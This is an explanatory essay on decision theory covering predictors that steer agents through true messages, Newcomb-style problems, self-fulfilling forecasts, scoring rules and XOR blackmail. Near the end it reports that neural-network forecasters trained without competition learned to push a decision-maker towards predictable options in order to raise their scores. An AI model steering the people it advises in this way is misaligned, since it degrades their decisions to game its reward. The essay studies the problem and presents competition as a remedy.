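# How a predictor that controls what an agent learns about itself can steer the agent's choices

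## What does it mean for a predictor to steer an agent?

In decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, a predictor is anything that can foresee, perfectly or with some error, what an agent will do in a given situation. Agents and predictors can be people or computer programs. A predictor that also controls what the agent learns about itself can influence the agent's choices without lying. It can work out how the agent would react to each thing it might say, then say whichever has the effect it prefers, or stay silent if that works better.

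Ruth is at a restaurant with her brother Dan, who has trouble choosing from menus. She knows from long experience that he ends up ordering whatever someone tells him he is going to order. Whether she says he will have the fish or the lamb, she will be right. Ruth would like to try the fish herself, so she tells him he will have the fish. She has said nothing false, but by choosing which prediction to make, she has chosen his dinner.

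*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to describing good reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. One obstacle is self-knowledge, because an agent that already knows what it will do has trouble working out what would happen if it did something else. One remedy is to keep the agent unsure of its own choice, for instance through epsilon-exploration, in which it takes each action with some small probability. But the problem returns if a predictor in the agent's surroundings knows what the agent will do and can tell it that, or some related fact. By choosing what to share, Demski and Garrabrant write, predictors can "manipulate the agent and choose their actions for them".

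### Agents inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant explain the setting with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant list four characteristics of embedded agents: they have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them.

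Emmy can be predicted because she is smaller than the world and made of ordinary parts. The world has room for a full description of her, even though she can't hold a full description of it in her head. Other ordinary parts can also run the same process she does, or something close to it. The model of Emmy might be an exact copy, a simulation, the notes of someone who has read her source code, or an old friend's sense of what she is like.

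No signal has to pass between the agent and the model at the moment of choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the two to working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 even if their designs differ. The model can also be imperfect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls it a common misconception that such cases need a perfect predictor, and gives the example of an artificial agent whose programmers know its inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

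### Evidential and causal decision theory

How a predictor can steer an agent depends on how the agent chooses. Most of the literature starts from expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, which is dull, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has one of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

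The words "if the agent performs the act" can mean two things. One reading uses conditional probability. The probability of a state S given an act A is

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A),

that is, the fraction of A's probability in which S also holds. The formula has no value when P(A) is zero, which is one way that self-knowledge causes trouble: an agent certain that it will not do A gets 0/0 when it asks what A would lead to.

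One event can be evidence for another, and so change its conditional probability, without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads on the second becomes more probable, although the first toss doesn't affect the second. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, even if the action doesn't cause the outcomes it indicates. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility and ignore whatever the action merely indicates. The two theories agree in the student's case because studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it.

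They disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

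| | Predictor foresaw "only B" | Predictor foresaw "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. Conditional on taking only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Conditional on taking both boxes, box B is only 1% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes only box B. With these prizes, it would do the same for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate, because the higher chance of getting $1,000,000 would still be worth more than the certain $1,000.

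A CDT agent reasons that the money is already in box B or it isn't. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the agent takes both. The predictor foresees this, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years. People who favour one box point out that those who take one box end up rich. Their opponents answer that those people are rich because of what was already in the boxes when they chose. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports the opponents with the example of a friend who can see into box B and wants the best for you. She would advise you to take both boxes whether box B was empty or full, so you know her advice without hearing it.

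### When the agent can see the prediction

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor doesn't tell the agent what she predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem, in which the agent can see what is in both boxes. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind.

Here EDT and CDT again lead to the same choice. Once the agent can see the million, its choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is there. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000, so agents of both kinds would take both. The predictor predicts this and leaves the box empty in 99 cases out of 100. An agent that would take only the box with the million finds it full in 99 cases out of 100.

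Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should take one box even when it can see the million, and they admit that the most common opinion is against them. Whoever is right, this case differs from the original in that what the agent sees depends on what it would do on seeing it. The predictor predicts how the agent would react to seeing the million, and that prediction determines whether the agent ever sees it. To describe the agent, we therefore need its response policy, which specifies an action for each thing it might see or hear, and not just the action it ends up taking.

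Ruth has a preference about what Dan eats, and no rule requires her to mention the fish, whereas Drescher's predictor follows a fixed rule and has no preferences of her own. Besides rewarding or punishing a disposition the agent already has, a predictor with Ruth's freedom can search the agent's response policy for the reaction it wants and show the agent whatever triggers that reaction.

### Lies, threats and ordinary persuasion

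People often influence one another by choosing which truths to tell, and those truths are mostly about the outside world. A shopkeeper may mention a kettle's good reviews and leave out the bad ones. This can badly mislead a customer, but the reviews are the same whether or not she buys the kettle. The truth of Ruth's remark, however, depended on how Dan responded to it. He ordered the fish because he had heard the remark, and his order made it true. If she had said "lamb", that would have been true instead. A message is consistent if it is true given the state of the world and the action the agent takes on hearing it, so Ruth had two consistent messages to choose from even though they contradicted each other.

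This also distinguishes steering from lying. An agent that expects lies can easily defend itself by disregarding what it hears, as Yudkowsky and Soares mention in passing. But if a predictor sends only consistent messages, a suspicious agent will find no lies. Dan, for example, could check every forecast his sister has ever made about his dinners and find them all correct.

A threat influences an agent by changing the consequences of its options. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and a stock-trading program at least $150 million, unless the program pays $100 million within a day. Once the virus is out, paying saves the program money, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher also relies on prediction, releasing the virus only when quite sure of getting paid, but without the virus the program would have no reason to pay.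 A predictor that purely steers changes only what the agent knows when it chooses, without attaching a new penalty or reward to any option. Some cases of steering look like threats. In XOR blackmail, for example, a letter asking for money arrives only if either a disaster has happened or the agent will pay, but not both.

### Who is choosing?

Demski and Garrabrant point out that the predictor holds only half the power. Suppose the menu had two dishes and Dan always ordered the one Ruth had not told him he would order. Then any prediction she told him would be false. They observe that no one can set up the scenario with an agent like this, because the predictor must either be inaccurate or keep its prediction from the agent. Vladimir Nesov makes the same point in a comment on *Decision Theory* (2018), the version of the chapter that Demski and Garrabrant posted on the forum LessWrong. He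 writes that an agent's decision can depend on the prediction in any way, and that if the agent always contradicts the prediction, the predictor will not give one.

Dan's contrariness does not make him unpredictable, though. Ruth may know what he will order, as long as she keeps the prediction from him. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes such a prediction as an odd kind of knowledge, because the person it concerns can falsify it by learning it. Ruth can still prove afterwards that she had it by sealing it in an envelope that Dan opens only after he has ordered. So contrariness only rules out some of the things a predictor can truthfully tell an agent. The predictor can still say nothing, or share a fact other than the prediction.

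Or suppose that Dan always orders lamb, whatever anyone says. Then "you'll have the lamb" is the only true forecast, and Ruth, who wants the fish, can't change his order. Her powers of prediction are the same in both cases. She controls his dinner completely in one and not at all in the other only because his response policy is different.

Demski and Garrabrant pose the puzzle in two parts. A powerful predictor can control an agent by selecting among the consistent possibilities. But the agent's pattern of responses determines which possibilities are consistent, and the agent can arrange that pattern to its own advantage.

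The second half is useful only to an agent that can choose its pattern. Dan never chose to be suggestible. The EDT and CDT agents in the transparent Newcomb problem don't choose a pattern either. They work out the best action given what they see, and their response policy is only a by-product of that. Updateless decision theory (UDT) takes up Demski and Garrabrant's suggestion directly: the agent picks the response policy that looked best before it observed anything, then follows it. Some causal decision theorists accept a weaker version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can grant that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes.

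## When can a true prediction decide what the agent does?

Ruth could choose Dan's dinner because she had two forecasts to choose from and either would have come true. Other agents leave a predictor with only one true forecast, or with none. To work out which, let r be the agent's response policy, so that r(m) is the action the agent takes on hearing the message m, and let w be the state of the world apart from that action. The predictor can truthfully send m in world w only if

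m is true when the world is w and the agent does r(m).

The messages that pass this test are the consistent ones.

To steer an agent, a predictor goes through each message m it could send and works out r(m), the action the agent would take on hearing it. It discards the message if it would turn out false, and otherwise lists the action. It also lists what the agent would do on hearing nothing, since silence can't be false. The list then contains every action the predictor can bring about without lying. If there is more than one, the agent takes whichever one the predictor prefers; otherwise the predictor has no influence.

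Suppose Ruth knows whether the kitchen has run out of lamb. "The lamb is off" is true or false regardless of how Dan reacts. "You'll have the fish" is true only if he then orders the fish. "Either the lamb is off or you'll have the fish" combines the two. If the lamb is off, Ruth can truthfully say this whatever Dan would order. If the kitchen still has lamb, she can truthfully say it only if hearing it would lead him to order the fish.

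### Two actions and four policies

In a small game, an agent can do A or B, and a predictor must first announce which the agent will do. The agent gets 3 if the predictor announces A and the agent does A, 1 if the predictor announces B and the agent does B, and 0 if the action doesn't match the announcement. A response policy specifies an action for each of the two announcements, so there are four possible policies.

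| Response policy | On hearing "A" | On hearing "B" | Announcements that come true | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conform | A | B | "A" and "B" | 3 or 1, as the predictor prefers |
| Always A | A | A | "A" | 3 |
| Always B | B | B | "B" | 1 |
| Contrarian | B | A | none | 0 after any announcement |

A predictor that prefers B can hold the conforming agent to a payoff of 1 every time, even though the agent never seems to make a mistake. After hearing "B", it gets 1 for doing B and 0 for doing A. After hearing "A", it gets 3 for doing A and 0 for doing B. Any agent that hears the prediction and then takes the action with the highest payoff will conform, whether it follows EDT or CDT. The agent that always does A gets 3, but only because it would still do A and accept 0 if it ever heard "B".

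With n actions and one plain forecast for each, there are nⁿ response policies, and (n − 1)ⁿ of them make every forecast false. That is a quarter of the policies when n is 2, and the share rises towards 37% as n grows. Across all the policies, the average number of forecasts that come true is exactly one, because each forecast has a 1 in n chance of matching the action it leads to. For the conforming agent, all n come true, so the predictor can bring about any of the n actions with a true forecast.

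### Agents that do the opposite

Philosophers call the contrarian's case the paradox of predictability. If an agent's behaviour follows from facts about it, then someone who knew those facts could apparently tell the agent what it was about to do. But an agent that does the opposite of whatever is announced makes any such announcement false. Even a lamp can do this, without any mysterious freedom, if it is wired to turn off when someone types "on" and turn on when someone types "off". Nesov notes that a program that does this is trivial to write.

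The philosopher Amanda Askell breaks the paradox into three assumptions in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*. Researchers have a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, as long as they don't see its predictions. A rebellious subject named Bob refuses to do anything that a prediction gives a probability of 50% or more, and does whatever it puts below 50%. The researchers ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer. The assumptions are:

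- Prediction: some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- Rebellion: some process, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: the rebellious process can run with the predicting process as a part of it.

They can't all be true. In similar puzzles, people give up different ones. The halting problem shows that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop, so there Prediction fails. In the grandfather paradox, a time traveller sets out to kill his own grandfather, and most people conclude that he can't, so they give up Rebellion. Askell finds it implausible that Bob would be unable to defy a prediction someone else had shown him, and unsatisfying to suppose that the machine would break down whenever the researchers tried to show him one. That leaves giving up Prediction, which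 she thinks may not matter much, because the failures arise where a prediction affects what it predicts.

The researchers may still know exactly how Bob will react, as Ruth does with a contrary Dan. He will refuse if they show him 80% and go ahead if they show him 20%. But no number they could show him would still be accurate after he had seen it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mapmaker in the same position. She wants an accurate map of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will look at her map and then build the road to prove it wrong. She could know exactly which route each map would lead to and still be unable to draw an accurate map.

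Contrariness protects an agent only from predictors that tell the truth. Researchers willing to lie could get Bob to do anything by showing him a low probability that he would do it, and stop him by showing him a high one. In the small game, a lying predictor could get the contrarian to choose B by announcing "A". The contrarian would then get 0, less than the conforming agent ever gets.

### What randomising changes

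An agent can also choose by tossing a coin. In the forum discussion of his chapter with Demski, Garrabrant considers a game of matching pennies against a predictor that can foresee the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of each toss. Each player picks heads or tails, and the agent wins if the two match. The predictor picks heads if the agent's probability of heads is below one half, and tails otherwise. An agent that always picks heads always loses. One that picks heads 70% of the time wins 30% of the games, and one that picks heads half the time wins half of them.

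In the small game, an agent could respond to "A" by doing A and to "B" by tossing a coin. "B" would then be false half the time, so a predictor that never risked being wrong would have to announce "A". A predictor that could risk being wrong could still announce "B", and the agent would get 0.5 on average, half of what it would get by doing as predicted.

The predictor can also make a true forecast if the agent randomises. Suppose Bob's resistance is gradual, so that if the researchers show him a probability p of going ahead, he goes ahead with probability 1 − p. If they show him 80%, he goes ahead only 20% of the time, but a forecast of 50% is correct, though of little use to anyone who wants to know what he will do. Unlike Askell's Bob, this Bob changes his behaviour smoothly as the forecast changes, and economists made that the central condition when they studied the problem for whole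 societies.

### When a public forecast can come true

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied whether a forecast can come true after the people it concerns hear it and react. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, sets out Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem. Suppose the forecast is a single number, such as a price, that must lie between a lowest and a highest value. Let R(P) be the value that results after everyone has heard the forecast P. The forecast comes true if R(P) = P, which means P is a fixed point of R. R has at least one fixed point if it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

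For a single number, the result can't be below the forecast when the forecast is k, the lowest possible value, or above it when the forecast is K, the highest. So as the forecast moves smoothly from k to K, the two must be equal at some point. For several numbers at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is more general.

The standard example is an economist who foresees a glut of wheat and a low price. Growers believe her and plant something else, so the glut never comes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that wheat would sell for $120 a tonne if she published nothing, and that publishing a forecast of P dollars leads to a price of 300 − P/2 dollars. A published forecast of $120 would be wrong, because the price would be $240, but a published forecast of $200 would come true. That is $80 higher than the forecast that would have been true if she had kept it private. Herbert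 Simon applied the theorem to elections in 1954, where a published forecast may also change how people vote.

Critics have accepted the proof but disputed its assumption of continuity. Harel collects their examples. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%. Newspaper readers treat a forecast of 42.8752% as 43%. Shoppers respond very differently to $39.99 and $40. The sociologist Richard Henshel suggested that the theorem might be correct but apply to no cases. Harel draws the milder conclusion that where continuity fails, a true public forecast may or may not exist, so each case has to be examined separately.

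How much this matters depends on how far the result jumps when the forecast changes slightly. If no forecast comes exactly true, the result must at some point jump from above the forecast to below it, and a forecast at or just beside that point misses by no more than half the jump. If votes shift one at a time, the error is at most half a vote, which is five percentage points in the town of ten and negligible in a national election. Askell's Bob is the worst possible case because his probability of acting jumps from 100% to 0% when the forecast reaches 50%, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points.

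A small change in a forecast can cause a large change in the outcome even when nobody is trying to defy the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients can be true, because a forecast of 70% or less leads to a 90% chance of death and any higher forecast leads to a 20% chance. A forecast of exactly 70% comes closest, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would announce it, and the patient would go without the extra care.

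The theorem also assumes that the forecaster knows how people will react. Harel argues that people sometimes react in ways nobody could have foreseen, and gives the example of an engineer who hears that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and invents a way to stop it. People who deliberately defy forecasts are a further problem. Grunberg and Modigliani compared forecasting for such people to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first, and thought the case had little practical importance. Harel is less sure, because firms under a price cap might deliberately produce less than an official predicted, so that the resulting shortage discredits the official and the government raises the cap. He grants that such cases are hard to verify, since the firms would hide what they were doing.

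Later theorists have disagreed about how often true public forecasts exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes instead that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence events. Its standard of accuracy comes from work on "outcome indistinguishability", in which a forecaster succeeds if a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at the probabilities she forecast.

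Even Bob can be predictable by a standard like this if the forecaster randomises. Suppose she tosses a coin each time to decide whether to show him 49.9% or 50%. Bob goes ahead whenever he sees 49.9% and refuses whenever he sees 50%, so he goes ahead half the time, and the average forecast is about 50%. Each forecast is still at least 50 percentage points off from what Bob does when he sees it, but a test too coarse to separate 49.9% from 50% won't detect these errors.

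### Which true forecast gets announced?

A proof that some forecast would come true leaves open how many would, and whether any of them is good for the people who hear it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the strength of the forecast. If the newspaper puts the chance of a run at p, the actual chance becomes

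f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term vanishes when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts would be exactly right. The bank and its customers are the same in all three cases. A newspaper could therefore print 10% if it wanted the bank to survive, or 90% if it wanted the bank to fail, without telling its readers anything false.

Harel points out that self-fulfilling predictions pose no special problem for a scientist, because they only make it easier to be right. The bank's customers, though, have a problem only because the prediction fulfils itself. Harel also counts a prediction as self-fulfilling only if people believe it and act on that belief, which is a narrower definition than the model of consistent messages requires. He therefore excludes a scientist's prediction of how many newspaper reports on scientific articles will appear, if it comes true only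 because so many newspapers report the prediction itself, whether or not any editor believes it. The distinction matters to a philosopher of science who wants to isolate the effects of belief, but a predictor trying to steer someone can use any reaction, whatever its cause.

A self-fulfilling forecast can also be very far from what would have happened without it. Suppose a concert hall holds 500 people, 300 would come if nobody published a forecast, and attendance is always one less than the published forecast, down to a minimum of zero. If the hall forecasts 300, 299 people come. The only forecast that comes true is zero. If attendance were instead always one more than the forecast, up to the limit of 500, the only true forecast would be 500. A two-person difference in how the public reacts therefore changes the only true forecast from zero to 500, and the number who would have come without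 a forecast doesn't affect it in either case.

Most forecasts change behaviour only a little, but those that prompt people to do something new are more worrying. A shopkeeper who hears from a trusted source that she will make no profit next year may close the shop and so make no profit. If she had heard nothing, she might have had an ordinary year.

People can be in this position when they predict their own behavior. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of self-confidence. Someone who believes she can improve will work at it and improve, while someone who believes she can't will not try, so both beliefs come true. The post recommends choosing the more productive belief, which is sensible advice for someone who makes her own predictions, but if someone else makes them, that person chooses instead.

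### Rewarding accuracy

Ruth wanted the fish, but a forecaster who has no such preference and wants only to be accurate may still influence what happens. The usual way to reward accuracy is a proper scoring rule, which scores a forecast against the outcome so that the forecaster expects to score highest by reporting what she really believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Under the quadratic rule for two outcomes, a forecaster who gave probability p to the outcome that occurs receives 2p − p² − (1 − p)².

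This works if her forecast has no effect on the outcome. The theory has long rested on that assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in a 1956 paper quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). The bank example shows what happens when the assumption fails. An honest forecaster expects to score 0.82 if the chance of a run is 10% or 90%, but only 0.52 if it is 60%, because outcomes close to certain are easier to forecast well. So she would never choose the true forecast of 60%, and she would be indifferent between a bank that is probably safe and one that will probably fail.

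She can do better still by exaggerating. If she announces that a run is certain, the actual chance rises to 94.6% and her expected score rises to 0.892, the highest she can get. She has no interest in the bank, yet the scoring rule rewards her for overstating the danger and causing most of it. The same rule would have rewarded honesty about anything she couldn't influence.

A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post about this problem, explains that as she varies her forecast, she gains points both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. The commenter suggests that this could also explain human overconfidence, since confidence can itself increase a person's chance of success. Under the quadratic rule, her expected score at a fixed point p changes at the rate (4p − 2) f′(p) as she raises her forecast, where f′(p) is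 how strongly the actual chance responds. This rate is zero only if p is one half or the chance doesn't respond. Otherwise, she can raise her expected score by moving away from the accurate forecast, unless that forecast is already 0% or 100%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one self-fulfilling forecast in which some other forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, a highest-scoring forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never self-fulfilling. They also bound the error of the highest-scoring forecast. With two outcomes and the quadratic scoring rule, the error is at most 10 percentage points if each one-point change in the forecast moves the actual probability by at most 0.2 points. In simulations of 948 randomly generated environments with five outcomes,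 substantial errors were common.

With two outcomes, a better scoring rule can fix this. If the person who pays the forecaster knows a limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast, she can choose a rule under which every best-paid forecast is as close to the truth as she likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that any such rule must penalize the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents near one half. With three outcomes, under any rule she chooses, there is some situation within the limit where a best-paid forecast is wrong by more than a certain amount, and that amount grows with the forecaster's influence.

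Neither result rules out a forecaster preferring one true forecast to another. Oesterheld and colleagues show in an appendix that when there are two outcomes, a forecaster who chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule will always pick the highest or the lowest. Better rules can make her nearly honest about the chance of a bank run but still leave her with a reason to want that chance to be very high or very low.

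They consider it more promising to change what the forecaster optimises. She could treat the chance of a run as fixed, report it, see how her report has changed it, and report again. In the bank example, the chance of a run then depends on her first forecast, settling at 10% if she starts below 60% and at 90% if she starts above it. Her final forecast is true, and she reaches it without trying to make the outcome more predictable.

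The two forecasters differ much as causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) do. Suppose the outcome depends on someone else's prediction of the forecaster's report, so the report itself has no causal influence on it. A CDT forecaster would treat the outcome as fixed and could settle only on a self-fulfilling forecast. An EDT forecaster would treat each possible report as evidence about the outcome and choose the one with the highest expected score, which usually isn't self-fulfilling.

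### Setting forecasters against each other

An agent could ask for a separate forecast of what would follow each action she might take. Since she reacts to a forecast by choosing an action, and each forecast already assumes a particular action, her reaction can't make the forecast true or false. But the forecasts can still change which action she takes, and nobody tests the forecasts for the actions she doesn't take.

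Hudson takes an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants to choose the better of two options, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. She pays her forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. If he is honest about both options, she takes the first and his expected score is −0.69. If he falsely says the first has a 20% chance of success and is honest about the second, she takes the second and his expected score rises to −0.56. He therefore gains by steering her to the worse option, because its outcome is more predictable, and his lie is never exposed because she never tries the first option.

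Hudson proposes hiring at least two forecasters and paying each one his own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable outcome, because that raises everyone's score equally and the gains cancel out. The decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast she has received for each option and then takes the best option. If one forecaster gives the first option 20% and his rival honestly gives it 50%, she still takes it. The liar's expected score is then −0.92 to his rival's −0.69, so he expects to lose 0.22 overall. Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster could gain by changing his report alone, the decision-maker takes the option she would have chosen had she known the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all forecasters, options and outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can achieve that whatever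 her preferences.

The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson also trained neural networks to forecast in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained without competition learned to push the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Networks trained to compete didn't learn to do this, and competition also reduced the behavior in networks that had already learned it.

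Competition removes only the motive to steer that comes from the score. A forecaster with a stake in the decision, as Ruth had in the fish, may still steer if the result matters more to them than the points they lose.

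## How can a predictor profit just by choosing when to speak?

Ruth could choose between two forecasts. A predictor with only one message can still profit by steering an agent if she can choose when to send it. The standard example is XOR blackmail. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", and an "exclusive or" of two statements is true when exactly one of them is true.

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, an agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. It doesn't know whether the rumour is true. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out and drafts a letter. She then predicts what the agent would do on receiving it. She sends the letter if exactly one of the following is true, and otherwise stays silent:

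- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay her on receiving the letter.

The letter states only this rule. It contains no threat, because the predictor didn't bring the termites and doesn't offer to remove them. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor never makes a mistake, which leaves four cases.

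| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter arrives; agent loses $1,000 | No letter; agent loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter; agent loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives; agent loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose the letter has arrived and the agent follows EDT. It conditions on each action in turn. If it pays, the letter can be true only if the house has no termites, so it expects to lose $1,000. If it refuses, the letter can be true only if the house has termites, so it expects to lose $1,000,000, and it therefore pays. Its initial estimate of the chance of termites does not affect this calculation, so it would have paid any sum below $1,000,000.

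The two policies compare very differently before any letter arrives. If the chance of termites is 1%, the expected losses are:

- Refuser: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000
- Payer: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

The $990 difference is what the predictor expects to earn per house. An owner's willingness to pay affects when she sends a letter, but not whether the house has termites. Out of 10,000 such houses, 100 have termites. If all the owners would pay, she writes only to the 9,900 without termites and collects $9.9 million. If all the owners would refuse, she writes only to the 100 with termites, who get a free warning, and she collects nothing.

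### The original version

In the forum post *Exploiting EDT*, Benya Fallenstein (2014) imagined an EDT agent that plays the stock market. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal is about to bring down the chief executive of a company it has invested in, which would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher has the agent's source code and is extremely good at predicting such systems.

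The researcher could sell the agent this information, but it wouldn't be worth much, because the agent's expected loss from the scandal is only 0.4% of $150 million, or $600,000. Instead, the researcher works out whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked. If there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and it wouldn't, the researcher sends an e-mail. The e-mail explains the procedure, says that one of these two cases holds without saying which, and asks for $100 million.

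The agent loses $100 million conditional on paying and $150 million conditional on refusing, so it pays. Averaged over both possibilities, an agent with this policy expects to lose $100.2 million, while one that would refuse expects to lose $0.6 million. Soares and Fallenstein later published the case as "Evidential Blackmail" and made the researcher a perfect predictor. The researcher here needs only a piece of news and a good model of the agent, whereas their researcher with the computer virus had to create a danger to both researcher and agent.

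### Managing the news

The EDT agent pays because it values an action partly as a sign of things the action can't affect. In 1981, the philosopher David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". The usual example was the smoking lesion problem. It describes an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and causes fatal lung cancer. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. An EDT agent that enjoys smoking but would much rather not have cancer doesn't smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion.

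Fallenstein had long been uncomfortable with this example, because an artificial agent would know its own utility function and so would already know whether it valued smoking. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also object that the problem requires an agent to be unsure of its own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent's beliefs can't be accurate if everyone around it follows EDT too, because none of them would smoke and so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers abandon the example. In XOR blackmail, the agent can know its own desires perfectly and have only true beliefs, because the predictor's rule guarantees the correlation.

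Newcomb's problem is not a clear test of Lewis's charge either. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, point out that some theories recommend taking one box for reasons unrelated to managing the news. One is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. Unlike CDT, FDT recommends taking one box, but both theories recommend against paying in XOR blackmail.

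### Two reasons to refuse

A CDT agent refuses to pay, by the same reasoning it uses in Newcomb's problem. The termites were either there or not before the letter came, and paying can't change that, so paying costs the agent $1,000 more than refusing, whatever the chance of termites.

An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure produced a different output. It treats an accurate predictor's model as another instance of that procedure, so it assumes the prediction would change along with its action. In Newcomb's problem, it concludes that the opaque box will be full if it takes only that box, so it leaves the $1,000 behind. In XOR blackmail, its decision procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites, so it refuses to pay too.

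CDT and FDT agents that have received the letter and refused to pay give different answers when asked what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent answers that it would still have received the letter, still have had termites, and lost another $1,000, which means it imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake. The FDT agent answers that the letter would never have come. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the CDT agent gets the right result here by reasoning that loses it a lot of money in Newcomb's problem.

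Refusing is the better policy unless termites are certain, because paying is worse when there are no termites and makes no difference when there are. As the four cases show, payers and refusers with termites both lose exactly $1,000,000. Soares and Levinstein instead explain FDT's verdict by saying that refusing is better whether or not there are termites, because an agent that had termites and paid would lose $1,001,000. But a perfect predictor never sends the letter to a payer with termites, so no one loses that amount.

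### The tickle defence

Some philosophers deny that a well-informed EDT agent manages the news. Ellery Eells developed their argument, the tickle defence, in the early 1980s, and Huttegger (2023) examines it in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose something in an agent's make-up causes both its action and whatever the action is a sign of. If the agent is rational, this cause can influence the action only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore already has all the evidence the action could give it.

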